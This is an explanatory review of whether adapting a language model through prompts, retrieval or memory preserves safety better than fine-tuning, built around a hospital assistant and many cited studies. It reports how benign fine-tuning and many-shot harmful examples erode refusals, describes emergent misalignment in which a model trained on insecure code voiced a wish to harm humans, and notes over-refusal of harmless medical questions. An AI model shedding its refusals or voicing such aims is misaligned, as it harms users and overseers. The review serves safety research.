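# Does adapting a language model without changing its weights keep it safer than fine-tuning?

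## Two ways to adapt a language model, and what would count as keeping it safe

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while it answers. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant and refuse dangerous requests. An organisation can adapt this general-purpose model to a particular job by training it again, which changes the weights, or by giving it text to work from, which does not.

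The choice of method matters for safety because the same weights hold a model's knowledge and produce its refusals, so training meant to change one can disturb the other. Leaving the weights unchanged might preserve the safe behaviour, but this has to be tested by experiment. Experiments can also show whether wrong or malicious material does more harm as training data or as text in the prompt.

### A hospital builds an assistant

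Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers ward staff's questions about drugs and patient discharge. The hospital has a general model and a set of vetted questions and answers.

It could use supervised fine-tuning, which runs the model on the questions and adjusts its weights until the vetted answers become more probable. The training sets can be large; *Medical LLMs*, a 2025 comparison, used 47,457 question-and-answer pairs from medical websites. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use a less demanding method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, then adds their product to the original to give W₀ + BA. A square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank two needs only 49,152. LoRA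 is still a form of training, because the model that answers the nurse runs on W₀ + BA rather than W₀.

The hospital could instead change the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it answers. The simplest way is to add an instruction, such as "follow our formulary" or "send suspected overdoses to the duty toxicologist." The hospital could add in-context demonstrations, which are a few questions and answers for the model to imitate. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts this as a kind of learning, although no parameters change. The hospital could also set up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages in the guideline library that match the question and adds them to the context. When a guideline changes, the hospital can then replace the document without any training.

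A system with stored memory writes notes as it works and reads them back in later sessions. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, distinguish this from plain retrieval because a memory system must also decide what to write down, when to revise it and what to delete.

Hospitals often combine the two approaches. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, reviewed 35 clinical studies, of which 17 used retrieval, seven used fine-tuning and 11 used hybrid systems. They judged 25 of the 35 to be at high risk of bias and called for standardised safety reporting, so the clinical literature is weak evidence about safety.

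### The difference in symbols

Write p(y | x; w) for the probability that a model with weights w gives answer y to question x. Fine-tuning adds some change d to the weights:

p(y | x; w) becomes p(y | x; w + d), for every x.

Context adaptation adds a text c and keeps w:

p(y | x; w) becomes p(y | c, x; w), while c is present.

The basic reason to worry about fine-tuning is that the change d does not depend on the question. It is present when a nurse asks about warfarin, when a porter asks for a limerick, and when somebody asks how to make a nerve agent. Context has a narrower reach in the formula, but in practice it can reach as far as d. If the hospital puts the same instruction before every question, that instruction reaches every user of the assistant. Retrieval is narrower because c then depends on x, so a corrupted page on anticoagulants ordinarily enters only the conversations whose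 questions retrieve it.

The two methods also differ in how long they last, though again the distinction is not strict. The change d stays until someone replaces the weights, while c disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system keeps notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes note-keeping as an update rule in which the next state of the memory depends on its current state, the new input, the system's own action and the feedback on that action. The assistant's answer on Monday can therefore become part of its context on Tuesday, and Du warns that one bad entry can contaminate the memory for many steps. Useful text can also be lost, because systems that run for a long time often condense old history into summaries, then condense the summaries. Du gives the example of a rare but vital instruction (never touch the production database) that survives one round and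 is gone by the third. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows how the context route can lose a safety rule that exists only as text.

Context has a clearer advantage for inspection and removal. A pharmacist can read c but cannot check the numbers in d line by line. In a survey comparing storage types, Han and colleagues judge stores outside the weights strongest on tracing where an item came from and on logging its deletion, and storage inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion. The hospital can remove a bad page by deleting it. It can undo a fine-tune by restoring a saved copy of w or, with LoRA, by subtracting BA, which Hu and colleagues point out recovers the original exactly, but either step discards the whole adaptation. If a dozen of the 47,457 answers were wrong, the hospital could not remove a corresponding piece of d, and the dependable remedy would be to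 train again without them. Deleting a bad page also leaves behind any notes the assistant wrote while that page was in its context.

None of this shows that behaviour stays put when the weights do. Nothing in the notation keeps p(y | c, x; w) close to p(y | x; w), and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make the point exact. Inside a language model, a layer called attention blends the question with the context and passes on a vector, A(c, x); with no context it would pass on A(x). The next layer multiplies that vector by a weight matrix W. Now add to W the patch

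ΔW = W [A(c, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W A(c, x), which is what the context would have produced. So for any context and any question, there is a small change of weights that would have had the same effect. This patch is different for each question, and the model neither computes nor stores it, so the effect lasts only while the text is in the context. Still, the result refutes the idea that context is inherently a weaker way to change a model than training. It doesn't show how much a given context changes a given model's behavior, because the identity holds for a recipe as well as for a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat safety training).

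### Why a few examples can change a model's conduct

The leading account of how context works treats it as evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, continues with "Polish". Nobody told it that the task was nationality. Documents seen in training tend to stick to one underlying theme, so a model that predicts them well has to work out the theme from the opening lines, and it does the same with a prompt. In symbols,

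p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | theme, prompt) p(theme | prompt) d(theme).

As examples accumulate, p(theme | prompt) concentrates on the theme they share. Xie and colleagues proved this for an artificial training distribution and checked it on a small synthetic dataset, so for commercial models it is a well-motivated analogy more than a theorem. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with biased coins. Language models often started from the wrong odds but updated on the flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias, which suggests that one line of safety instruction may not hold against a page of bad examples.

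The inferred theme can be a character as well as a task. *The persona selection model*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training the model to give wrong medical answers strengthens the evidence that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic, which also changes its answers to questions unrelated to medicine. The longer post, also titled *The persona selection model*, extends the reasoning to context, arguing that a prompt filled with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this assistant obeys them. Anthropic says it does not know how complete the account is.

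In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of answers in the style of an unpleasant character, such as a psychopath, and measured how often it then answered in the same style. With no other intervention, their formula for the log odds of the model answering in character after N examples is b + γN^(1−α), where b is the starting belief, γ the weight of the evidence and α a discount for repetition. For example, with the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the chance of answering in character is 2% after four examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The chance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The full formula, which also covers direct changes to the network's internal activity, predicted held-out behaviour with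 an average correlation of 0.98.

The fit is very good, but the target was rather easy. The test questions had yes-or-no answers, the models were small, and Bigelow and colleagues chose these characters partly because models adopt them within 128 examples. The shape of the curve is the part that carries over. A hospital that tries ten bad examples, sees no effect and declares the context route robust may have tested only the flat part of the curve. Combining this account with Anthropic's suggests, as a conjecture, that fine-tuning shifts b in every conversation, while examples add the second term only in the conversation that contains them.

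### Measuring safety, and against what

Experimenters mostly use three measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Some papers report its complement instead. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) reports a compliance rate, which is one minus the share of refusals. The unsafe response rate is the share of answers that a judge labels harmful. The refusal rate and the unsafe response rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce something vague and useless. A high refusal rate is also not good in itself, since an assistant on a hospital ward could achieve one by declining every question about morphine.

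Judged alignment on unrelated questions is meant to catch problems that those two measures miss. An experimenter might adapt a model to medicine, ask whether it would accept being switched off, and score the reply. This measure matters because of emergent misalignment, in which narrowly harmful examples lead to broad misbehaviour. *The persona selection model* recounts the best-known case, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a wish to harm humans.

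The judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that his judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but caught only 77% of medical answers already known to be harmful. He also samples each unchanged model twice to check how much apparent drift is noise. He calculates that telling apart misalignment rates as low as 0.4% and 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

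Behavioural drift is a change in conduct outside the task, and it needs a baseline. Suppose the hospital measures refusal rates and gets these invented figures:

| Route | Untouched model | Clean material | Corrupted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Context | 90% | 88% | 73% |

Corrupted training data lowered the score by 25 points relative to the untouched model, and corrupted context lowered it by 17, so training looks much worse. But relative to the same method with clean material, the drop was 15 points in each case, so the corruption did equal damage. Both comparisons are correct. The extra loss under fine-tuning came from fine-tuning itself, not from the corrupted data. Kaplan's tests show a similar pattern. A small open model refused 87.1% of harmful requests untouched, 78.6% after training on correct medical advice and 62.3% after training on harmful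 advice. With only 35 requests, though, the first of those drops is within the noise.

### The comparisons that would settle it

To learn whether adaptation itself does damage, an experimenter should adapt the model by both routes using the same clean material, then compare each result with the untouched model. In the table, the losses are 10 points and 2 points. If the material differed, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the route.

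To compare how bad data affects the two routes, the experimenter needs to give both the same amount of corrupted material, with the same share of harmful examples, and should measure each route against its own clean version. Dai and Patel found that harmless and harmful demonstrations are not interchangeable, so the clean and corrupted prompts must contain the same number of examples and differ only in content. Equal amounts are hard to arrange across the two routes, because a training run uses tens of thousands of pairs, while the prompts that Bigelow and colleagues built stopped at 128 examples. If corrupted examples in the prompt do no damage, the context route may be more robust, or it may just have received less corrupted material.

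Neither test measures how well the assistant does its job. An instruction that changes almost nothing will leave refusals almost unchanged, but it will also leave the hospital with a general model that answers questions about its formulary no better than before. A fair test therefore also has to bring both versions to the same score on the medical task, using whatever mix of examples and documents that takes, before comparing how they behave elsewhere. This comparison is closest to the hospital's actual decision, but it is possible only if the version adapted through context can reach the fine-tuned model's score.

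## Whether prompts, examples and retrieval reach the skill of a fine-tuned model

Prompts, examples and retrieval can match a fine-tuned model's score on some tasks but not others. They do best when the model is large and the task is to reason from facts that fit in the prompt. Fine-tuning does best when answers must follow an exact form or the model has to be small. The best-controlled evidence comes from experiments with invented facts. Tests in medicine, finance and law are more realistic, but they rarely compare the two approaches under the same conditions.

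### The same facts, in the prompt or in the weights

If the hospital's formulary lists each brand of tablet with its active ingredient, an assistant that knows a certain brand contains warfarin should also be able to say which brands contain warfarin. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can draw such inferences from facts in its context, and whether it can do so after training on the same facts. They worked mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and used made-up facts so the model could not already know the answers.

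One dataset came from earlier research on the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when the question starts from B. It has 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description. The test gives the description and offers the right name and three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in its context, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning, it got nearly every answer wrong, although random guessing would get a quarter right. The fine-tuned model picked wrong names that it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. Its near-zero score therefore reflects both a failure to reverse and a bias toward those names. The gap between the two methods was smaller on the other tests.

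Two small datasets used nonsense words. In one, the model learned from statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Putting the statements in context again worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The other dataset had 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", which imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning beat chance here, perhaps because word association is enough to solve some syllogisms, but context did much better than fine-tuning.

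The richest dataset had the structure of real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, but with nonsense words and the facts spread over 2,200 short articles. On reworded facts, context was somewhat better than fine-tuning. It was clearly better on reversals and syllogisms, but barely better on categories for which the articles gave only the parent category and the model had to infer everything else. The fine-tuned model also got some reversals right on this dataset. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has a second way to connect eagles with birds. A formulary is more like this set of related facts than a list of unconnected celebrities, so context would probably give the hospital a moderate advantage.

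The advantage of context over fine-tuning also depended on the model. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model with eight billion weights, putting the documents in context worked less well than fine-tuning on some questions, including the syllogisms. Even the larger model did much worse on the celebrity test when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense. Long prompts also caused interference, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context. The two methods therefore did not use exactly the same material. They tested only Gemini models.

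### Adding the missing inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason about text in its context to improve the fine-tuning. They gave a model one sentence at a time and asked for everything that follows from it. Given "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it should write "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the full dataset in the context, picked out one document and asked what follows from it when combined with the others. They added the results to the training set and fine-tuned on the expanded set.

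With these additions, fine-tuning did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test and better on many of the other tests. They also helped the 8B model. The additions contained no new information, since everything in them followed from the original text. The model could not use those consequences after ordinary fine-tuning, but its weights could store them once the training data stated them explicitly.

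With this method, the hospital would train the model on both "this tablet contains warfarin" and "warfarin is in this tablet". This takes extra computation before training, and the pharmacist has more to check, because any wrong inference the model makes also becomes a training example.

### Learning a form

Some jobs involve little inference. To write a discharge letter, for example, the assistant mainly has to reproduce a layout and a tone. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, isolated this kind of learning by using grammars that generate meaningless strings of symbols. They gave the same strings to 18 open models, with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights, both through fine-tuning and as examples in the prompt. Then they tested whether the models could tell new valid strings from invalid ones that differed by a single edit.

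Ghosh and colleagues score a model by AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a random valid string than to a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They argue that this is fairer than comparing the probabilities of valid strings directly, because those probabilities also depend on the prompt's form and the model's earlier training.

After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for instance), every model scored above 0.99. With in-context learning from up to 32 strings, the most that every model could fit in its context, the averages for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning usually scored higher than in-context learning on the same number of strings, and its lead grew as the number rose, although three of the 7B models did nearly as well with in-context learning. On altered grammars the two methods did equally well, and both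 succeeded only on the variant closest to the original. Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar hurt in-context learning far more than fine-tuning, so a prompt full of rare codes may work worse than the same prompt in ordinary words.

This does not contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because recognising another string from the same grammar is imitation, whereas working out that all troff are yomp takes a step of reasoning. They also ran a small experiment on learning a procedure, using invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions. Learning from examples in context did better when there were few examples and then levelled off, while fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. This result fits both studies.

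Earlier research had favoured prompting partly because most comparisons set large prompted models against much smaller fine-tuned ones. A study might compare a prompted GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, to a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, with 350 million. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out this mismatch in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* and repeated the comparison with Meta's OPT models at matched sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, using 16 examples for each method. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and were then tested on misleading pairs that share words but differ in meaning. The fine-tuned models generalised to the misleading pairs about as well as the prompted ones, and often better.

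Mosbach and colleagues got good results from the smaller fine-tuned models only by choosing among saved versions according to their performance on misleading pairs. When they chose by performance on ordinary pairs, only the largest models generalised well. Fifty misleading pairs were enough to make the choice, so a hospital could do the same if it knew in advance what kind of question might mislead its assistant. Choosing this way gave fine-tuning an advantage, but Ghosh and colleagues found that some studies that favoured context had been unfair to fine-tuning, because they had fine-tuned for only a single pass through the data.

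### Medicine, finance and law

The best-controlled medical comparison favours fine-tuning. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested Google's general Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, both with four billion weights, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemma 3 scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with retrieval. MedGemma scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with retrieval. The 6.8-point gain from medical training was statistically significant, but neither change from adding retrieval was.

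The models are the same size, but MedGemma had learned from Google's medical training data, while the retrieval system searched explanations for other exam questions. Buskila also notes that such questions depend more on weighing several findings than on looking up a fact, and that a 4B model may struggle to use three extra passages. The result is good evidence about small models on exam questions, but much weaker evidence about a large model answering questions from the hospital's own formulary.

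The hospital could also use a better general model. In a larger set of tests, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by average win rate. On the tests with checkable answers, medical training raised the 27B Gemma from 0.461 to 0.502, but the general Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.663 with ordinary prompts. Medical training helped less when the starting model was already strong. Baichuan M3, a medical model with 235 billion weights, scored slightly below its general base on checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

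The gap between MedGemma and Gemini cannot be attributed to the choice between fine-tuning and prompting, because the models also differ in size, a problem Mosbach raised about other comparisons. The gap can still decide which model the hospital uses, if it is allowed to send patient data to an outside provider. General models have also improved quickly enough to overtake specialised ones of similar size. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training raised two models' scores by about 17% and 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average.

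The clearest case for prompting comes from finance. Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025), in *FinCoT*, put 1,032 questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams to several models. They compared a plain question with a general request to reason step by step, and with a prompt containing diagrams of how experts work through each type of problem. Fin-o1-8B is a finance model built on Qwen3-8B, so the comparison holds size and starting point almost constant (scores in %):

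| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step request | Expert diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before assistant training | 63.2 | 72.6 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 82.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning on | 88.2 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| Fin-o1-8B, trained on finance | 79.7 | 79.4 | 77.2 |

Finance training added about five points to plain Qwen3-8B's score, and asking the plain model to reason step by step added eight. Extended reasoning, which the general model already offered, added 14. The expert diagrams helped the base model most, but a structured prompt with no financial content had already raised its score to 78.5%. Most of its gain therefore came from reasoning before answering, and only about two points came from the experts' methods. This suggests that the general model already had most of the financial knowledge it needed, but a general model may lack such knowledge of a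 hospital's private formulary.

Methods that leave the weights unchanged can also improve a fine-tuned model. In *A Role-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for Financial Education Question Answering with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini with textbook retrieval and a round of criticism scored 69.9%, against 65.2% for FinGPT, a fine-tuned finance model, on its own. With the same retrieval and criticism, FinGPT scored 72.9%.

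In law, the lead has alternated between specialised and general models. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), from the legal software company Harvey, reports that Harvey's proprietary models beat the leading general models on its own new benchmark. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that by early 2026 general models had risen from 60% to 90% on that benchmark. In June 2026 a specialised model took the lead again, on a newer and harder Harvey benchmark. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that further training raised the share of grading criteria met by the open model GLM-5.1 from 0.853 to 0.913, above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These are vendors' results on a vendor's tests, but they suggest that a fine-tuned model's advantage may last only until the next generation of general models, and that training a newer model can restore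 it.

### Where fine-tuning still wins

Fine-tuning has an advantage on tasks with a fixed output format. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a model to extract 26 items, such as the parties and the renewal date, from contracts. On 24 contracts, it scored 0.842 on F1, which penalises both missed and wrong items, while the best of five general models scored 0.820. They work for the company that makes the trained model, and they calculated no confidence intervals. The trained model had also learned from 89,517 labels in the required format, whereas the general models were given only a description of it, with no worked examples. Some of the scoring required an exact match, so part of the small lead may come from formatting more than understanding.

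Examples in the prompt do not always make a model as skilled as a fine-tuned one. In *EURO-5K* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama model beat prompting with examples by 13 points at finding reporting duties in EU law. Very small models can do well at this kind of work after training. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports an F1 of 94.75% for a model with 0.8 billion weights that extracts merchants' details from bank transactions, two points below the best 8B model.

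Small models can sometimes use prompts well, though. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates prompt writing. A language model reads the record of failed attempts, proposes a better instruction and keeps it if the score improves. On Qwen3-8B, this method beat reinforcement learning by an average of 6% over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by rewarding successful answers. But GEPA does not always do this well. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested seven small models on sorting incoming questions, and worked examples gave the best result for four of them and GEPA for none.

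Cost per query can also decide between prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt with c tokens (word pieces) of fixed instructions and examples adds pc to the cost of every question, where p is the price per token. If training the same model costs T and makes that text unnecessary, it pays for itself after T/(pc) questions. With invented figures of 20,000 tokens, $2 per million tokens and $2,000 for training, the prompt adds four cents per question and training breaks even at 50,000 questions. The saving is larger if training also allows a smaller model. Lincoln and colleagues reported that their model cost 78% to 97% less per contract than the general models when it processed contracts in batches. But running a model in-house is not always cheaper. Warner and colleagues estimated that the best open model in their tests cost more per question than the cheapest commercial ones.

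Some tasks involve more material than any prompt can hold. Harvey describes work on company takeovers where a single task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents. Without further training, no system it tried met more than 43.8% of the grading criteria, and Harvey reports significant gains from training on such tasks. The documents differ from deal to deal, so the training presumably improves how the model searches them, and the model still has to get the facts from its context.

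### Safety in these comparisons

Lampinen, Ghosh, Mosbach, Nitarach and their respective colleagues did not measure refusals, harmful answers or behavioural drift, and neither did Buskila. The finance result therefore shows that a prompt can match a fine-tuned model's skill, but not which of the two is safer. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using context for unfamiliar material, arguing that unchanged weights preserve a model's general abilities, but their experiments used strings of symbols and did not test conduct. Warner and colleagues list limited safety testing among the weaknesses of their benchmark.

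Some medical studies measured reliability, which is related to safety, and found that specialised models did worse than general ones. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), general models that read images were more accurate than medical ones of the same size on questions designed to expose invented findings. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medically trained 8B Llama model understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident.

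*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It scored clinical safety and effectiveness separately. A specialised model called MedGPT did well on both, while every general model scored lower on safety than on effectiveness. But MedGPT's developers had designed it to meet healthcare safety requirements, so it is unclear how much of its score comes from medical training and how much from deliberate work on safety.

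## Fine-tuning on data that contains nothing harmful

Training a model on entirely harmless data can make it answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and several groups have since found the same thing. The refusal rate fell by a few percentage points in some cases and by most of its original value in others. The drop Kaplan saw after training on correct medical advice is a small example. The size of the drop depends on the model, how it is trained and how the experimenter counts refusals, and some training methods prevent most of it.

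Fine-tuning on harmless data can also have side effects that a refusal test doesn't detect. A model may repeat an answer that was right in its training data in a situation where that answer is wrong, or learn a preference that the data never mentions.

### Five fields in a row

A hospital group might train one model on medicine, then add legal work, then programming. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tested what such a sequence does to safety. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that Meta released in 2023, and used LoRA to train it on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law, programming, finance and science, in that order. They ran the sequence five times with different random seeds. After each field they calculated a safety score from three percentages:

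safety = (refusal rate + truthfulness + (100 − bias)) / 3.

The refusal rate comes from 200 harmful requests, truthfulness from questions that invite popular false answers, and bias from questions about social groups. The table shows the average scores for ordinary LoRA, LoRA with 10% safety examples mixed into each field's data, and the researchers' method, SafeAnchor.

| Trained on | Ordinary LoRA | 10% safety examples | SafeAnchor |
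|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| + law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| + programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| + finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| + science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

The safer model, trained with SafeAnchor, was about as skilled as the one trained with ordinary LoRA. After training on three fields, the average score on the field tests had risen from 38.2 to 61.4 with SafeAnchor and to 62.7 with LoRA. After all five fields, it was 58.9 with SafeAnchor and 57.8 with LoRA. The order of the first three fields made little difference.

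SafeAnchor works by keeping the training away from the weight changes that would most affect safe behaviour. To find them, it uses 500 examples, some of which pair harmful requests with refusals and others harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example it computes a gradient g, a list that gives, for every LoRA weight, how much a small change in that weight would alter the log-probability of the correct answer. It then averages the products of these lists:

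F = (1/500) Σ g gᵀ.

The leading eigenvectors of F are the directions in which a small change to the weights alters the safe answers most. On average, about eight directions account for 90% of a layer's total sensitivity, even when the layer has 131,072 trainable parameters.

When SafeAnchor trains a model on a new field, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the protected directions. It replaces the gradient g with g − VVᵀg, where the columns of V are the protected directions. For example, if a model has two weights, the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4). The model still learns from the training example, but only through the second weight. Removing everything along the protected directions reduced skill by 4.4 points, so SafeAnchor keeps some of it at layers that matter less for safety.

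It also adds a penalty for changing the model's output on the 500 safety examples. After each field, it tests the model on another 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it on safety examples if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. This retraining happened three times in 15 rounds. Finally, it recomputes the protected directions, because they shift as the model changes. Removing the gradient components provided most of the benefit and by itself raised the score after three fields from 43.6 to 82.4.

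Few organisations would now choose a model from 2023. The researchers found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it is equally old. The safety score is also hard to interpret. A model that refused every harmful request and showed no bias would still need 74.2% on truthfulness to reach 91.4. Losing every refusal would lower the score by at most 33.3 points, so a fall of 66.5 points means that truthfulness and bias must also have got much worse. The paper never reports the three parts separately, and one appendix uses 91.4, the overall score, as the starting refusal rate. The ranking of the methods is therefore more believable than the exact scores.

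### Smaller losses in small models

A very similar recipe did much less damage to newer models. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on healthcare, law or finance. He used the same LoRA rank, learning rate and number of passes as *SafeAnchor* and two to three times as many examples, but trained each model on only one field.

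Before adaptation, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 1.5% and 8.5% of 200 harmful requests, respectively. Adaptation raised those rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points across clean training data and a version with deliberately misleading text added. Among the clean data, healthcare data raised the rate most for both models, taking Gemma's to 11.8%. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before adaptation, so its rate could not rise.

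Gemma's score on a multiple-choice truthfulness test fell by 10% to 13% of its starting value after fine-tuning on healthcare or finance data, while Llama's rose by about two points after fine-tuning on law or finance data. A hospital that tested only refusals would have missed most of the change in Gemma.

The first version of this study reported that Llama 3.2 failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on legal data, but the correct figure was 10.2%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the fine-tuned model often wrote a curly one, so the program missed those refusals. Paramkusham corrected the error by rescoring the saved answers. The corrected method still counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, even if the answer is useless to an attacker.

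### Why harmless training erodes refusals

One explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests after training but no longer acts on that recognition. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. Full fine-tuning on only 100 examples raised the unsafe response rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had a lower rate with LoRA, at 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

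The full fine-tuning settings were aggressive enough to lower the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 after the same 100 examples. A hospital would probably have noticed that something was wrong. The LoRA result is more relevant to a hospital with tens of thousands of questions and answers, because MMLU fell only to 65.3 while refusals were disappearing.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers measured how strongly each layer favoured the first words of a refusal and the first words of a compliant answer. In the damaged model, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This copying test is weak evidence, because the last layer's state almost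 completely determines the next word.

The ease of recovery is better evidence that the model had kept the knowledge it needed to refuse. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe response rate back to 0% after the 100-example training, and ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous. In a version of the model with heavy extra safety training, making every answer start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe responses from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. This would not be a practical fix for a hospital, because its assistant would apologise before every answer, including those about discharge times.

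*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss of safety as a side effect of reducing unnecessary refusals. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about how much insulin would kill a patient. Training on helpful answers to these requests teaches the model to answer them, and it may then also answer requests that really are harmful.

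One experiment tested this with two sets of harmless questions that the model initially refused at almost the same rate, 94% and 91%. In the first set, the model could learn to answer correctly by ignoring a superficial feature of the questions, a shortcut the second set didn't offer. After training on the first set, the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests, compared with 69% after training on the second. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is too large to dismiss. If the result carries over to medicine, the riskiest part of the hospital's data would be its answers about overdoses and controlled drugs.

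This cannot be the whole explanation, because training on questions that no model refuses can also make a model less safe. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B on 5,000 school maths problems, after which it gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful requests. When they trained it on 5,000 film-review labels instead, the rate was 6.2%. They had given the model its safety training themselves, with 10,000 examples, so it may have lost its refusals more easily than a commercial assistant would. The two explanations are compatible, because one describes which computation the training disturbs and the other describes a kind of data that disturbs it strongly.

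### Answers that are right in one setting and wrong in another

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on acceptable advice about choosing breeding animals by sex began to recommend choosing people by sex. The researchers call this context confusion. They tested it on three subjects, using four open models with three to eight billion parameters. For each subject, an OpenAI model wrote 1,000 acceptable training examples and 1,000 test questions in which the same behaviour would be wrong. Another model judged the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, as a range over the four models.

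| Training material | Test subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
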